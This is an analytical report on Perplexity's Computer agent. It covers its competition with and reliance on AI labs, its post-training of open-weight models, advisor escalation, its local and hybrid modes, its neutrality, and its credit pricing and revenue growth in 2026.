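The labs' agents differ from Computer in what their sellers own as well as in the models they use:

| Agent | Models | How customers pay | What the seller controls |
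|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Computer | From several labs, plus Perplexity's own | Perplexity subscription and credits | Harness, search index |
| Claude Cowork | Claude | Claude subscription | Harness, models |
| OpenAI's Codex | GPT | ChatGPT subscription | Harness, models |
| OpenAI's Dots | OpenAI's | Subscription, from $20 a month | Harness, models |
| Google's Gemini agents | Gemini | Google subscription | Harness, models, search index, browser, email service |

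Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Computer has become cheaper too. Perplexity opened it to all Pro subscribers on 13 March and began including a weekly amount of use in the paid Pro plan, also $20 a month, on 9 November, according to Zieminski. The two products now have the same entry price, although $20 may not buy the same amount of work from each.

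The labs also have far larger audiences. In the spring of 2026, Asplund put Perplexity at about 100 million monthly users, ChatGPT at about a billion and Google's search engine at 4 billion. Most of those people don't use agents, so these figures are a better measure of each company's reach than of its agent's sales. OpenAI can promote Dots inside an app that its customers already open every day.

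Google may be the most dangerous of these competitors in the long run. Like Perplexity, it owns an index of the web, but it also owns Chrome, Gmail and Android. Computer needs a connector and the user's permission to read their Gmail, while Google already stores the messages. Google is also the only one of Perplexity's main suppliers that has long competed with it in search.

Customers can use rival agents side by side. Zieminski, who has used Computer almost daily since its launch, has given up choosing between Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude and uses all three. Zieminski's review also reports that Computer and Dots can hand tasks to each other, but it doesn't explain how the handover works or which company the user pays for the work.

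A handover between competing agents could help or hurt Perplexity, depending on which agent people use first, because the company that receives the first request decides who gets the rest of the work. If people start in Perplexity's Computer and it passes a purchase to OpenAI's Dots, Computer still coordinates the work. But if they talk to Dots all day and it calls on Computer only for research, Perplexity just supplies a tool for OpenAI's agent. OpenAI has an advantage here because it has about ten times as many users as Perplexity.

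Besides the labs, Perplexity competes with other companies that sell a choice of models, such as Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot offers one to programmers. A large business that doesn't want to depend on one lab, such as a bank, could also hire a consulting firm it already knows to help it use several labs' products. In February 2026, Goldman reported that Accenture had just signed agreements with OpenAI and the French lab Mistral and already had a partnership with Anthropic.

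Microsoft also worries about its dependence on outside models. According to Hale (2026), Microsoft and Meta want their employees to stop using Claude. Perplexity is far smaller and would find it much harder to replace its suppliers' models with its own.

### When a lab would profit from cutting Perplexity off

A supplier's power over Perplexity depends on what Perplexity's customers would do without that supplier's models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic makes a monthly profit of $20 from the tokens an average Computer subscriber uses and $80 from each subscriber to its own agent, Cowork. Cutting Perplexity off would then cost Anthropic $2,000 a month for every 100 Computer subscribers, and 25 of them would have to move to Cowork to make up for it.

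If Anthropic cut Perplexity off and GPT could do Claude's jobs in Computer almost as well, few customers would notice the change and Anthropic would lose money. If nothing could replace Claude, many more than 25 customers might leave Perplexity, although some would go to OpenAI or Google instead of Anthropic. Competition among labs therefore protects Perplexity, both because it can buy models elsewhere and because customers who leave can go to a lab other than the one that cut it off.

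Perplexity is most vulnerable to losing access to a lab's models when the lab is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026. If Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, it can sell the tokens Perplexity would have used to someone else. It then loses little or nothing by refusing to sell to Perplexity, and even a few new Cowork subscribers would make the refusal worthwhile.

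Perplexity sells a search API, which could give it leverage over model suppliers that buy it. Its executives have counted large technology companies among the API's customers, but of Perplexity's main model suppliers, only Google could be one of those companies. The API therefore probably gives Perplexity no leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Specialised or interchangeable suppliers

Srinivas's argument needs models to be different enough to be worth combining. His confidence about suppliers needs them to be similar enough to replace.

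An example shows how sharp this dilemma is. Suppose that Computer needs a model for planning, another for research and another for building. Three labs each lead in one of these jobs, with a score of 90. The table shows the average score across the three jobs, depending on how well each lab does in the two jobs where it doesn't lead:

| | Labs score 60 in other jobs | Labs score 85 in other jobs | Labs score 90 in other jobs |
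|---|---|---|---|
| One lab does everything | 70 | 86.7 | 90 |
| The best lab does each job | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The same mix after losing one lab | 80 | 88.3 | 90 |

When the labs are highly specialised, combining their models adds 20 points, and losing one lab removes 10 of them. When the labs are nearly equal, combining adds 3.3 points and losing one removes 1.7. In both cases the gain is about twice the loss, and Perplexity would still do better without one supplier than any agent built on a single lab's models. Specialisation does make losing a supplier more damaging, but it increases the gain from combining models by more.

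The example favors Perplexity by assuming that different labs lead in different jobs. Suppose instead that one lab's model scores 90 in every job and the others score 85. Combining the models would then add nothing, and losing access to the best one would lower Perplexity's score by 5 points. Perplexity would depend on that lab without offering anything better than the lab's own agent. It could still benefit if the leader changes often, since it can adopt the new leader's model while a lab has to wait for its own next release.

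The average also understates the importance of the planner, because a weak planner can spoil a whole report, while a weak research model spoils only one part. The lab that supplies the planner therefore has more power than the table suggests, as does any lab whose model is much better than the rest at checking finished work.

The middle column is probably closest to Perplexity's position in 2026. In the tests described earlier, several leading models had nearly the same overall scores but somewhat different strengths, and Perplexity has used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as its default planner. Because two or three labs make models good enough for most jobs, no single lab can charge much more than the others or do lasting damage to Perplexity by refusing to sell.

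This middle ground protects Perplexity less when several labs act alike. Google restricted OpenClaw users about five weeks after Anthropic's first block, and Axios expects the whole industry to move away from unlimited use. If computing power is scarce everywhere, switching suppliers won't restore the old price.

It offers no protection against copying. If several labs' models are good at most jobs, so are the labs' own agents. In the middle column, a customer who chooses one lab's agent over Computer gives up only 3.3 points, and might accept that to save money or avoid another subscription. Perplexity is therefore easier to replace under the same conditions that let it switch suppliers easily.

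Some companies have done well while buying from their competitors. At Computer's launch, VentureBeat compared Perplexity to businesses that built software on rented cloud computing and often captured more of the value than the cloud providers did. Snowflake, the data warehouse that Computer can connect to, runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell competing products. It can treat those clouds as near substitutes because customers pay for what its own software does with their data.

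Perplexity is in a weaker position than a data warehouse company that rents servers, because a better model can take over some of the planning and checking that Computer now provides, while a rented server doesn't do the warehouse's job. Customers would still need Perplexity for whatever the labs can't supply as well, such as its search index or a way to avoid depending on one lab.

Perplexity can also reduce its need for the labs by downloading open-weight models, which no supplier can then withdraw. Since August 2026, it has offered a version of Computer that runs entirely on customers' own hardware (Nuñez, 2026, *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*). This work uses no credits, and Perplexity pays no lab for it. The more of Computer's work such models can do well, the less the labs can charge Perplexity for the rest.

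## Adapting open models to need the rivals less

Open-weight models make Perplexity less dependent on the labs only if they can do Computer's work, so the company adapts them to its own harness. It runs them on servers it controls or on its customers' machines. By late 2026 it had adapted a large model for planning, a smaller one for desktop computers, and others for quick judgements about text.

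### What a company can do with downloaded weights

Perplexity's main method is post-training, which gives a finished model particular skills or behaviour. A company can train the model on records of successful tasks in its harness, or have it attempt tasks there and reward successful attempts. Either way, the model learns to work with the harness's tools and error messages. This gives Perplexity the advantage that frontier labs have when they train a model for their own agent.

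Open weights also let a company change how a model is built. *黄仁勋「每天都在用」的 Perplexity 开始重构 Attention，把「判断」做成了一个独立模型* (郑, 2026) reports that Perplexity did this with Decider v1.3, which it introduced in November 2026. Suppose Computer has to determine whether a web page lists prices, whether they are current, and whether the page is relevant. An ordinary language model would write out its answers one token at a time, whereas Decider reads the page once and returns a probability for every possible answer to all three questions.

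To build it, Perplexity took the layer that a language model uses to choose its next word and kept only the parts for labels such as A, B and C. It also changed the model so that each question can draw on the page but not directly on the other questions, which makes adding a question less likely to change the other answers.

Decider averaged 91.6% accuracy on 63 classification tasks, 6.54 points higher than Perplexity's previous classifier. During an internal security review, it processed a billion tokens from 7,000 agent sessions in a single day. Sending that much routine work to a frontier model would be expensive.

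### An orchestrator built on GLM-5.2

The planner is the most valuable part to replace, because every task depends on it. In July 2026 Perplexity introduced an orchestrator that it had post-trained from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Perplexity claimed that the orchestrator nearly matched the quality of Claude Opus 4.8 at about a third of the cost, and promised a paper. The paper it published in August was about a much smaller model for desktop machines, so it doesn't settle whether the July claim is right.

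The claim is plausible, mainly because GLM-5.2 was already good at this kind of work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* called it the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in coding harnesses. Towards AI's *TAI #210* reported that it came third on AA-Briefcase, a private test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable and Opus 4.8 but ahead of GPT-5.5, Computer's default orchestrator at the time. The test has 91 tasks from four long office projects, with nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Even Fable met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

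The saving may also come more from Z.ai's low price than from Perplexity's training. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens through Z.ai's API, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, while Claude Opus 5 had a list price of $25 in August. If Opus 4.8 cost a similar amount, the base model's price could account for the whole saving. To find out what Perplexity's training added, someone would have to run the original GLM-5.2 in the same harness on the same tasks.

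Other companies can get similar savings without training an orchestrator. NVIDIA offers a free routing library, NeMo Switchyard, that sends each step of a task to a suitable model. In NVIDIA's internal tests, the library matched the task completion of frontier models at roughly a third of the cost of using Opus 4.8 alone.

Harvey's *training a legal agent with applied compute* provides better evidence for the value of post-training. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, post-trained GLM-5.1, the previous version of Z.ai's model. The resulting model met 91.3% of the grading criteria on Harvey's own benchmark, more than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. But it met every criterion on only 12.6% of tasks, slightly fewer than Opus 4.8. Harvey could also concentrate on legal work, while Perplexity's orchestrator has to plan anything a customer asks for.

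Anthropic had released a stronger model than Opus 4.8, Fable 5, in June, and it was selling Opus 5 by August. Perplexity will have to repeat its training on newer base models to stay close to Anthropic's models.

### How a cheap model asks for help

In advisor escalation, a smaller, cheaper model does the work and calls a stronger one for the parts it flags as too difficult, which lets it handle harder tasks than it could alone. Perplexity uses this method in Portable Computer, the version of Computer that runs on a customer's own hardware.

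Suppose that the payroll firm's owner asks a local model to compare competitors' prices with the firm's own customer contracts. An escalation could go like this:

1. The local model notices a sign of trouble. It may have run the same failing command three times, or found that its totals don't match. Training on failed runs can teach a model to recognise such signs.
2. It writes a request that states the goal, what it has tried, what went wrong and what it needs to know. Portable Computer asks the owner for permission before sending anything, and the cloud model can't open files on the owner's machine, according to SiliconANGLE.
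3. The stronger model returns advice, which might be a correction, a new plan or a recommendation to stop. Here, it might point out that some contracts give annual prices and others give monthly prices per employee.
4. The local model resumes the task, converts the prices and finishes the spreadsheet.

A router has to choose a model before the work starts. This approach decides later, when there is more evidence of how hard the task is, and the user doesn't have to write any rules for it. The weak point is the local model's judgement. If it doesn't detect that the totals are wrong, it won't request help, and if it describes the problem badly, it may get good advice about the wrong problem. A long task can also stall if it needs permission while the owner is away.

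Anthropic offers the method too. In April, *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper Claude model consult Opus, and described it as a one-line change for developers. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the tool is a poor fit for single questions, which need no planning, and for work that needs the stronger model at every step. A developer who uses it pays Anthropic for both models. Perplexity can replace the cheaper model with its own, but it still has to pay a lab for the advice.

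### Training a model to ask only when it helps

The expected cost of a task is the cheap model's cost plus the escalation rate times the cost of a consultation:

*expected cost = c + r × k*

*c* is the cost of running the cheap model, *r* is the average number of consultations per task, and *k* is the cost of each consultation. If *c* is 5 cents, *r* is 1.5 and *k* is 20 cents, the average task costs 35 cents.

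A model that asks too often loses the savings, while one that never asks is no better than it was before. Training can balance the two by rewarding each success and subtracting a penalty for each consultation. The model should then learn to ask only when the expected benefit is greater than the price. Suppose that a finished task is worth $5 and a consultation costs 20 cents. Asking pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points:

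| Problem | Chance of success alone | With advice | Expected benefit | Worth 20 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | 95% | 97% | $0.10 | No |
| Broken spreadsheet formula | 40% | 80% | $2.00 | Yes |
| Missing source document | 10% | 11% | $0.05 | No |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model shouldn't ask the advisor every time it is unsure. The model is least likely to succeed when it is missing a document, but asking wouldn't help because the advisor doesn't have the document either.

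*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind, which predicts how useful the advice will be. Its experiments compare the rule with asking for advice when the model is uncertain, when a situation is unfamiliar, or on a fixed schedule. They also include deliberately corrupted advice, because a model that has learned to ask must not follow every answer.

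*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains a system to decide when to consult an advisor. During training, the system tries asking at different times and updates its estimates after each complete run, based on the outcome. The rule it learns stays fixed once the system is in use. The experiments include a control that asks at random. This comparison matters because extra help often improves results even when it is poorly timed.

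Another approach is to use the stronger model in advance. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a system that uses cloud models to optimise the local setup and then runs locally. This could cost less over many similar tasks, though it can't help with a problem nobody anticipated.

### What the 27B model achieved

At launch, Portable Computer offered two models with 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, and the other was PPLX 27B, which Perplexity had post-trained from it. Perplexity reported results on these tests, among others:

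| Test | Maker | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | Perplexity | 53 tasks in research, financial analysis and document creation | Qwen 82.6%, PPLX 85.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stanford University and Laude Institute researchers | Completing technical tasks with a command line | Qwen 59.6%, Qwen advised by Claude Opus 5 73.0%, Opus 5 alone 82.4% |

Post-training added 2.8 points on the knowledge-work test, or about one and a half of the 53 tasks, which is too small a gain to rule out luck. TechSpot reports that PPLX also used 678,000 tokens compared with Qwen's 520,000, so it needed about 30% more computation.

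The harness seems to have mattered more. Two other agent harnesses, Pi and Hermes, scored 77.6% and 74.0% on the same test. Perplexity wrote both the test and the winning harness, but Portable Computer also led on OpenAI's BrowseComp, scoring 66.7% against 50.2% for Pi and 43.9% for Hermes. Perplexity's search engine may explain part of that lead.

Perplexity designed the harness around the weaknesses of small models. It found that Qwen began to struggle beyond 100,000 tokens, although its context window is more than twice as large. Nuñez reports that the company therefore shortened the system prompt, kept only a few tools always available and had the software load other skills when needed. It also rewrote connectors for services such as Gmail as compact command-line tools and added automatic checks on how a task is going.

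The best evidence on escalation comes from Terminal-Bench, where advice from Opus 5 raised Qwen's score by 13.4 points and closed more than half of the gap to Opus. Perplexity estimated the cost of this combination at $0.415 per run, or about $0.57 per success. Using Opus throughout cost $0.65 per run, or about $0.79 per success.

The cost per success makes escalation look better than it is, because Qwen would have completed 59.6% of the tasks without advice. If Qwen's running costs are negligible, 100 advised runs cost $41.50 and produce 13.4 extra successes, at about $3.10 each. Giving all 100 tasks to Opus costs $65 and produces 22.8 extra successes, at about $2.85 each.

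A company could have done as well by assigning tasks at random. Giving 64 of every 100 tasks to Opus and the rest to Qwen would cost about the same as the advised runs, with about 74 expected successes instead of 73. Escalation would be better than random assignment only if running Qwen cost more than about 8 cents per task. This is one benchmark, and a one-point difference means little, but the result provides no evidence that the local model was good at selecting when to escalate.

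The result also limits how much independence Perplexity can claim. If nearly all of the $0.415 was for Opus, Anthropic would still receive almost two-thirds of what it would have earned for the whole job. Privacy is the stronger argument for escalation, because random assignment would send entire tasks to the cloud, along with any files they needed.

### Dividing work between local and cloud models

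Perplexity released three ways of using local models within two months:

| | Portable Computer | Hybrid compute | Local-first mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 25 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| Hardware | Nvidia machines | Apple silicon Macs | Apple silicon Macs |
| Where planning starts | On the device | In the cloud | On the device |
| Local models | Qwen 3.8 27B, PPLX 27B | Gemma E4B, Qwen3.6 35B, post-trained Qwen3.6 | Qwen 3.6, PPLX Pro |
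| Work in the cloud | Steps the user approves | Planning, web research, difficult reasoning | Steps the user approves |

In hybrid compute, a frontier model in the cloud still directs the work. It divides the task and gives the parts that involve private files to a subagent on the Mac. In the payroll example, cloud models would research the competitors while the Mac worked on the customer contracts. A filter on the Mac checks for private information before anything leaves it, and the user decides what to do with anything it flags. Perplexity demonstrated the system with a private equity associate's financial model and presentation, a task that ran for about 40 minutes without human input.

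This arrangement does more to protect data than to reduce Perplexity's dependence on its suppliers. Local work uses fewer of the labs' tokens, but the orchestrator still needs a cloud model to plan the task and combine the results. Android Authority's *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI* (2026) named Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the cloud models.

Portable Computer and the local-first mode remove that dependence for simpler tasks. Hall (2026) reports in *Perplexity's Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* that both the model and the agent directing the task run locally on the Mac and can work offline. They can use files and apps such as Mail and Numbers. A local agent still needs a connection to browse the web, so it could analyse the contracts on a plane but couldn't look up a competitor's current prices.

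The hardware limits who can use these products. Perplexity recommends at least 36GB of memory for the local-first mode (Voorhees, 2026, *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*). Portable Computer needs an Nvidia graphics card with at least 24GB of its own memory, or a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. Many people who pay $20 a month for Perplexity probably own none of this hardware. Those who do can take work off Perplexity's servers, but the rest will still depend on cloud models.

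### What Nvidia contributes

Nvidia, which has invested in Perplexity and has reportedly discussed investing more, helped develop Portable Computer and optimise it for the DGX Spark. Nvidia stands to gain because each customer who moves an agent out of the cloud may need to buy a machine. The DGX Spark had a list price of $4,699. Escalation saved 23.5 cents per task compared with using Opus throughout, so a customer would need to run about 20,000 tasks to recover that price. A law firm might buy one anyway to keep its files on the premises.

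Perplexity plans to offer Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it should run quickly on modest hardware. Nvidia says Perplexity is also fine-tuning a version of it. This would give Portable Computer an American base model and make Perplexity less dependent on Alibaba.

Perplexity would still have to rely on a powerful supplier, though one with different interests. Nvidia profits from any local agent that sells its chips, so it doesn't need Portable Computer to win. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026) announced simplified support for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent alongside Portable Computer. Perplexity therefore gets technical help but little protection from free competitors on the same machines.

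### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models came close to the frontier on some broad tests in 2026. GLM-5.2 ranked third among all available models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Towards AI judged that it had closed most of the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in ten weeks. A high rank on such an index may not reflect how well a model plans a long project in Computer.

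A small quality gap between open-weight models and the labs' models gives Perplexity bargaining power, because it could move much of its work to an open-weight model if a lab raised its prices sharply. But the gap widens again whenever a lab releases a better model. Perplexity also needs time to post-train each new base model, so its own version will lag further behind unless the training makes up the difference.

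The gap is much wider for models that fit on a customer's machine. Srinivas has conceded that local models remain far from the frontier, and Qwen trails Opus 5 by 22.8 points on Terminal-Bench. Local models may still be good enough for most everyday requests, as Hazy Research argues. But Perplexity charges up to $200 a month for projects that people can't easily do themselves, and those are more likely to need a frontier model.

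Perplexity itself still turned to GPT-6 Astra for difficult work on its own software two months after announcing its orchestrator, as OpenAI reported.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the open models Perplexity has adapted recently come from China. Z.ai made the base model for Perplexity's orchestrator, and Alibaba made the base models for PPLX 27B, the post-trained models for Macs, and both sizes of Decider. When VentureBeat asked about customers' concerns, Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, said that the company could evaluate the models itself, that local data stays on the user's computer, and that all of Perplexity's models run in the United States.

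Staff's reply addresses the fear that data will go to China, but it is less reassuring about the models. A model can have biases or hidden weaknesses wherever it runs, and an evaluation may not find them. macOS can block an agent from taking forbidden actions, but it can't detect bias in a financial analysis. Some government customers might also refuse to use a Chinese model whatever the evidence.

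There is also a commercial risk that Z.ai and Alibaba could stop publishing new models. Perplexity could keep its existing orchestrator, which would gradually fall behind. To keep up, it would have to switch to another company's base model, such as one of Nvidia's, and repeat its post-training. That would probably set Perplexity back less than suddenly losing its only planner would have in February.

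### Is Perplexity still neutral?

Perplexity has less reason to be neutral once it trains its own orchestrator. If a customer pays a flat subscription and Perplexity's model does the job for a third of what Opus costs, Perplexity keeps the difference. That gives it a reason to choose its own model even when Opus would do slightly better, which customers would rarely notice in a report.

Perplexity already favours its own models in some places. In hybrid compute, it recommended its post-trained Qwen over the two other local models. *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that users can choose the cloud orchestrator, but Perplexity picks the frontier models that assist the orchestrator. A bias in those choices would be harder for users to see than a bias in a menu of models.

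Perplexity is still less partial than a lab that offers only its own models, because it also sells access to Claude and GPT. Portable Computer's users will also be able to connect their own model and server, according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC*. Perplexity can still be neutral between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has an interest in favoring its own models over theirs.

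Training its own models also makes Perplexity less model-agnostic in the technical sense. In its August paper, Perplexity argued that developers should design a small model and its harness together, much as Amazon's researchers had concluded about agents in general. Perplexity can replace Qwen with Nemotron, but it would have to repeat the post-training and probably adjust the harness. Customers could run the same project twice, once with Perplexity's default models and once with models they choose, to check whether the company's preferences lower the quality of their results.

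## What Computer delivers, costs and earns

In March 2026 Perplexity published an estimate that Computer had done 3.25 years of work for the company's own staff in four weeks, over more than 16,000 queries, and saved $1.6 million in labour costs. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks* described this as internal testing. If the figures are right, Computer did as much in those weeks as 42 full-time employees.

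### How Perplexity estimated the savings

Perplexity said it measured the queries against "institutional benchmarks" connected with McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group, but its brief description doesn't explain how. Companies often make such estimates by multiplying the time a person normally takes to do a task by the number of times the software did it. Perplexity probably did something similar, using times from published studies.

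The three published numbers allow a rough check, but the result depends on what Perplexity meant by a year:

| | A year of 2,000 working hours | A year of 24-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| Total time saved | 6,500 hours | 28,470 hours |
| Time saved per query | 24 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Value of an hour | $246 | $56 |

The first reading is more likely, because the second would amount to 14 ordinary working years and Perplexity had no reason to understate its result. But $246 an hour is closer to what a consulting firm charges clients than to what most office workers cost their employers. At $75 an hour, the same time would be worth just under $500,000.

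Perplexity also didn't explain what counted as finished work, so a spreadsheet with the wrong prices may have counted the same as a correct one. Staff had to write the requests and check the results, and if this took ten minutes per query, it would cancel about 40% of a 24-minute saving. Some of the work might never have been done by hand. If an employee orders ten competitor reports only because they are cheap, the time it would have taken to write them hasn't been saved.

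Even at $5 per query, running Computer for 16,000 queries would cost $80,000, a small part of the claimed saving. The bigger problem for Perplexity's argument is that the study didn't compare Computer with another agent. Claude Cowork might have saved the same staff just as much time.

### What outside users found

Perplexity planned to show reporters Computer working at the February briefing, but cancelled the demonstration because it found flaws in the product hours before the event, according to TechCrunch's *Perplexity’s new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models*. Software often has faults shortly before its release, so the cancellation is little evidence of how Computer performs now. However, some of the early coverage was not based on independent testing. TechCrunch, for example, based its description of Computer's abilities on examples from Perplexity's website.

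Zieminski's November review gives Computer these scores:

| Aspect | Score out of 10 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Turning research into a finished product | 9 | Parallel subagents, cited sources and usable files |
| Small apps and dashboards | 7 | Fast first versions, but expensive attempts to deploy them |
| Recurring work | 7 | Automations work, but the user has to check them |
| Privacy and security | 7 | Local mode on the Mac, but Perplexity keeps consumer data by default |
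| Predictable costs | 5 | The cost per task still varies widely |
| Overall | 7.5 | Worth it for research that the user reviews |

The review gives one enthusiast's opinions, and Zieminski sells guides to using Computer. But it is more useful than a first impression because it covers nine months and several changes of planner. On launch night, Computer produced two small apps, four sets of research and an automation for Zieminski, who now says that taking all night to do this would be grounds for complaint. The review recommends Computer to analysts, writers and founders, but not to programmers who need a fixed price per task.

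Costs seem to get out of hand most easily in programming. When an app fails to deploy, an agent can try one fix after another, and each attempt uses more credits. In a guide to saving credits, Zieminski, who also publishes as Karo, calls Computer "one of the easiest ways to spend a lot of money". At Perplexity's standard rate, a long bug-fixing job that used 20,000 credits would cost $200, as much as a month of the most expensive consumer plan.

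A software developer's review on mejba.me, *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week*, praises Computer's parallel research but reports that it spent hundreds of credits on the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence because it "never once asks a clarifying question". Computer has a tool for asking questions, but the planner apparently didn't use it. Since May, Computer has drafted plans for users to approve, which should prevent some of these mistakes if users read them closely.

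Neither review tests whether mixing models helps. When a reader asked how Computer compared with Claude Cowork, Karo replied that the two were similar in many ways but Computer was "faster, smoother and more expensive". Karo made this informal judgement without listing tasks or giving measured times.

No one seems to have published a controlled comparison of the two products, or of Computer and OpenAI's agents, on the same office projects. Perplexity's own benchmarks cover its search methods and the version that runs on customers' hardware. Zieminski also scored Computer highest on research, where Perplexity's search index could account for much of the quality whichever models Computer used.

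### From a $200 plan to credits

When Computer launched on the $200-a-month Max plan, Perplexity told Fortune that Pro and business customers would get it within weeks. Pro subscribers got it in March, but their plan included no regular supply of credits, the units Perplexity uses to charge for Computer's work.

Perplexity's help page on credits puts the price at $1 for 100. Ordinary searches are free of credit charges. As of September 2026, the plans included the following amounts, with the business prices taken from other accounts:

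| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | None | 4,000 |
| Max | $200 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Enterprise Pro | About $40 per user | 500 | None listed |
| Enterprise Max | $325 per user | 15,000 | None listed |

Max subscribers get $100 worth of credits each month for their $200, along with the plan's other features. Unused monthly credits expire. Someone who runs out can buy more, and Computer pauses any unfinished tasks until they do. By default, a Max account can spend up to $200 a month on extra credits, so the total bill can reach $400. Customers can raise the $200 limit to $5,000.

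Perplexity refunds credits if a task fails because of an error on its side, such as a crashed tool. It doesn't refund them if Computer finishes but does the job badly, if the task costs more than the customer expected, or if the customer stops it partway through. The developer whose request Computer misread would not qualify for a refund. The page is also inconsistent about what happens to purchased credits when a customer cancels. In one place it says they remain in the account for up to a year, and in another that the customer loses them.

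In September, Perplexity extended credit charges beyond Computer to browser control in Comet, and paying Pro subscribers objected, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026). An assistant that could click through websites had been one of Comet's main attractions.

In November Perplexity began including some Computer use in the $20 Pro plan, but it limited Teammates, agents with a continuing role such as monitoring bug reports or tracking a market, to individual Max subscribers. Sugue (2026) reported in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* that even customers on the business plans don't get them by default. It makes sense to try Teammates first on the plan with the most credits, because an agent that works continuously can use far more computing power than one that produces an occasional report.

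### The price of two tasks

The payroll firm's report on its competitors closely matches an example on Perplexity's help page, "a competitive landscape report with pricing and feature comparisons." The page lists this as a complex task, which typically uses 350 to 950 credits, or $3.50 to $9.50. Adding a spreadsheet and a web page might move the job into the next category, at $8.75 to $22.75.

A Max subscriber's monthly credits would cover 10 to 28 reports in the cheaper category, at about $7 to $20 each if the firm used its subscription for nothing else. That is much less than the cost of a day of an analyst's time, but the saving depends on the report needing little correction. Two hours of checking at $50 an hour would add $100, which is more than Computer would cost for the report.

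The second task is an audit of how well a website is set up for search engines. *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)* (Zieminski, 2026) reports that the audit cost about 40 credits in a new conversation and 200 to 320 at the fiftieth message of a long one. In dollars, that is about $0.40 in the new conversation and up to $3.20 in the long one, with no difference in quality.

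The difference arises because a model has to process the earlier conversation again before each reply. If every message adds the same amount of text, the model reads one unit for the first message, two for the second and 50 for the fiftieth. In total it reads:

*1 + 2 + … + 50 = 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 units*

Fifty separate conversations would require only 50 units. In practice, summaries and discounts for repeated text reduce the gap, which may be why the audit cost five to eight times as much rather than 50 times as much. The same problem arises within a single agent task, because each web page the agent reads and each error message it receives can add to the text the model processes at the next step.

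Customers can hardly predict this from the official figures. The help page lists light tasks at about 15 to 70 credits in its summary but 100 to 350 in its table. Zieminski's research runs used 50 to 70 credits, and simple tasks about 31. Perplexity says a very large project can use 9,800 credits, or $98.

### Why agents are hard to sell for a flat fee

A flat fee works well when customers cost roughly the same to serve, or when the expensive ones are rare. Agents make both less likely, as the labs found with their own subscriptions, because a customer can start hours of work with one sentence and schedule it to repeat daily.

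In Zieminski's examples, someone who runs a little research each week might use 1,500 to 2,500 credits a month, someone who schedules a daily automation would use at least 3,000 on that alone, and someone building software with several agents can exceed 10,000.

Suppose serving three such customers costs $20, $60 and $160 a month. A seller charging everyone the average, $80, would break even. But the first customer would probably leave for something cheaper, and the average cost of serving the remaining two would be $110. If the seller raises the price to match, the second customer has a reason to leave too. Economists call this adverse selection, and a seller can avoid it by charging by usage.

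Perplexity sells a subscription that includes some credits and charges for any use beyond them. This protects it from losses on its heaviest users, because it has to pay the AI labs by the token. It also moves much of the risk to customers, who pay for a long task even if the result is poor.

Charging by credits also gives Perplexity less incentive to make Computer efficient than a flat fee would. Under a flat fee, the company pays for every pointless attempt to fix a program, but with credits it may earn money from those attempts. Competition limits this problem, because customers who keep paying for failed work can switch to ChatGPT or Claude. Perplexity has also added live credit tracking and spending limits, which is some evidence that it isn't trying to hide the cost.

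### Annualised revenue in 2026

Perplexity's revenue grew very quickly after it launched Computer and started charging for credits. The company is private and doesn't publish accounts, so the figures come from several kinds of source. Huxiu's *3个90后创业4年，公司估值2000亿* (2026) gives its revenue at the start of the year. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Shift to AI Agents Boosts Revenue 50%*, the March figure comes from documents seen by the Financial Times, which published *Perplexity monthly revenue jumps 50% in pivot from search to AI agents* on 8 April.

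The April figure in Asplund's comparison is an estimate by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The August figure accompanied The Information's report on investment talks, relayed by Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* (2026). The latest figure is Srinivas's own statement, reported in Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

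| 2026 | Annualised revenue | Equivalent per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | Under $250 million | Under $21 million | Press report |
| March | More than $450 million | $38 million | Estimate in documents seen by a newspaper |
| April | $500 million | $42 million | Outside estimate |
| August | More than $750 million | $63 million | Press report |
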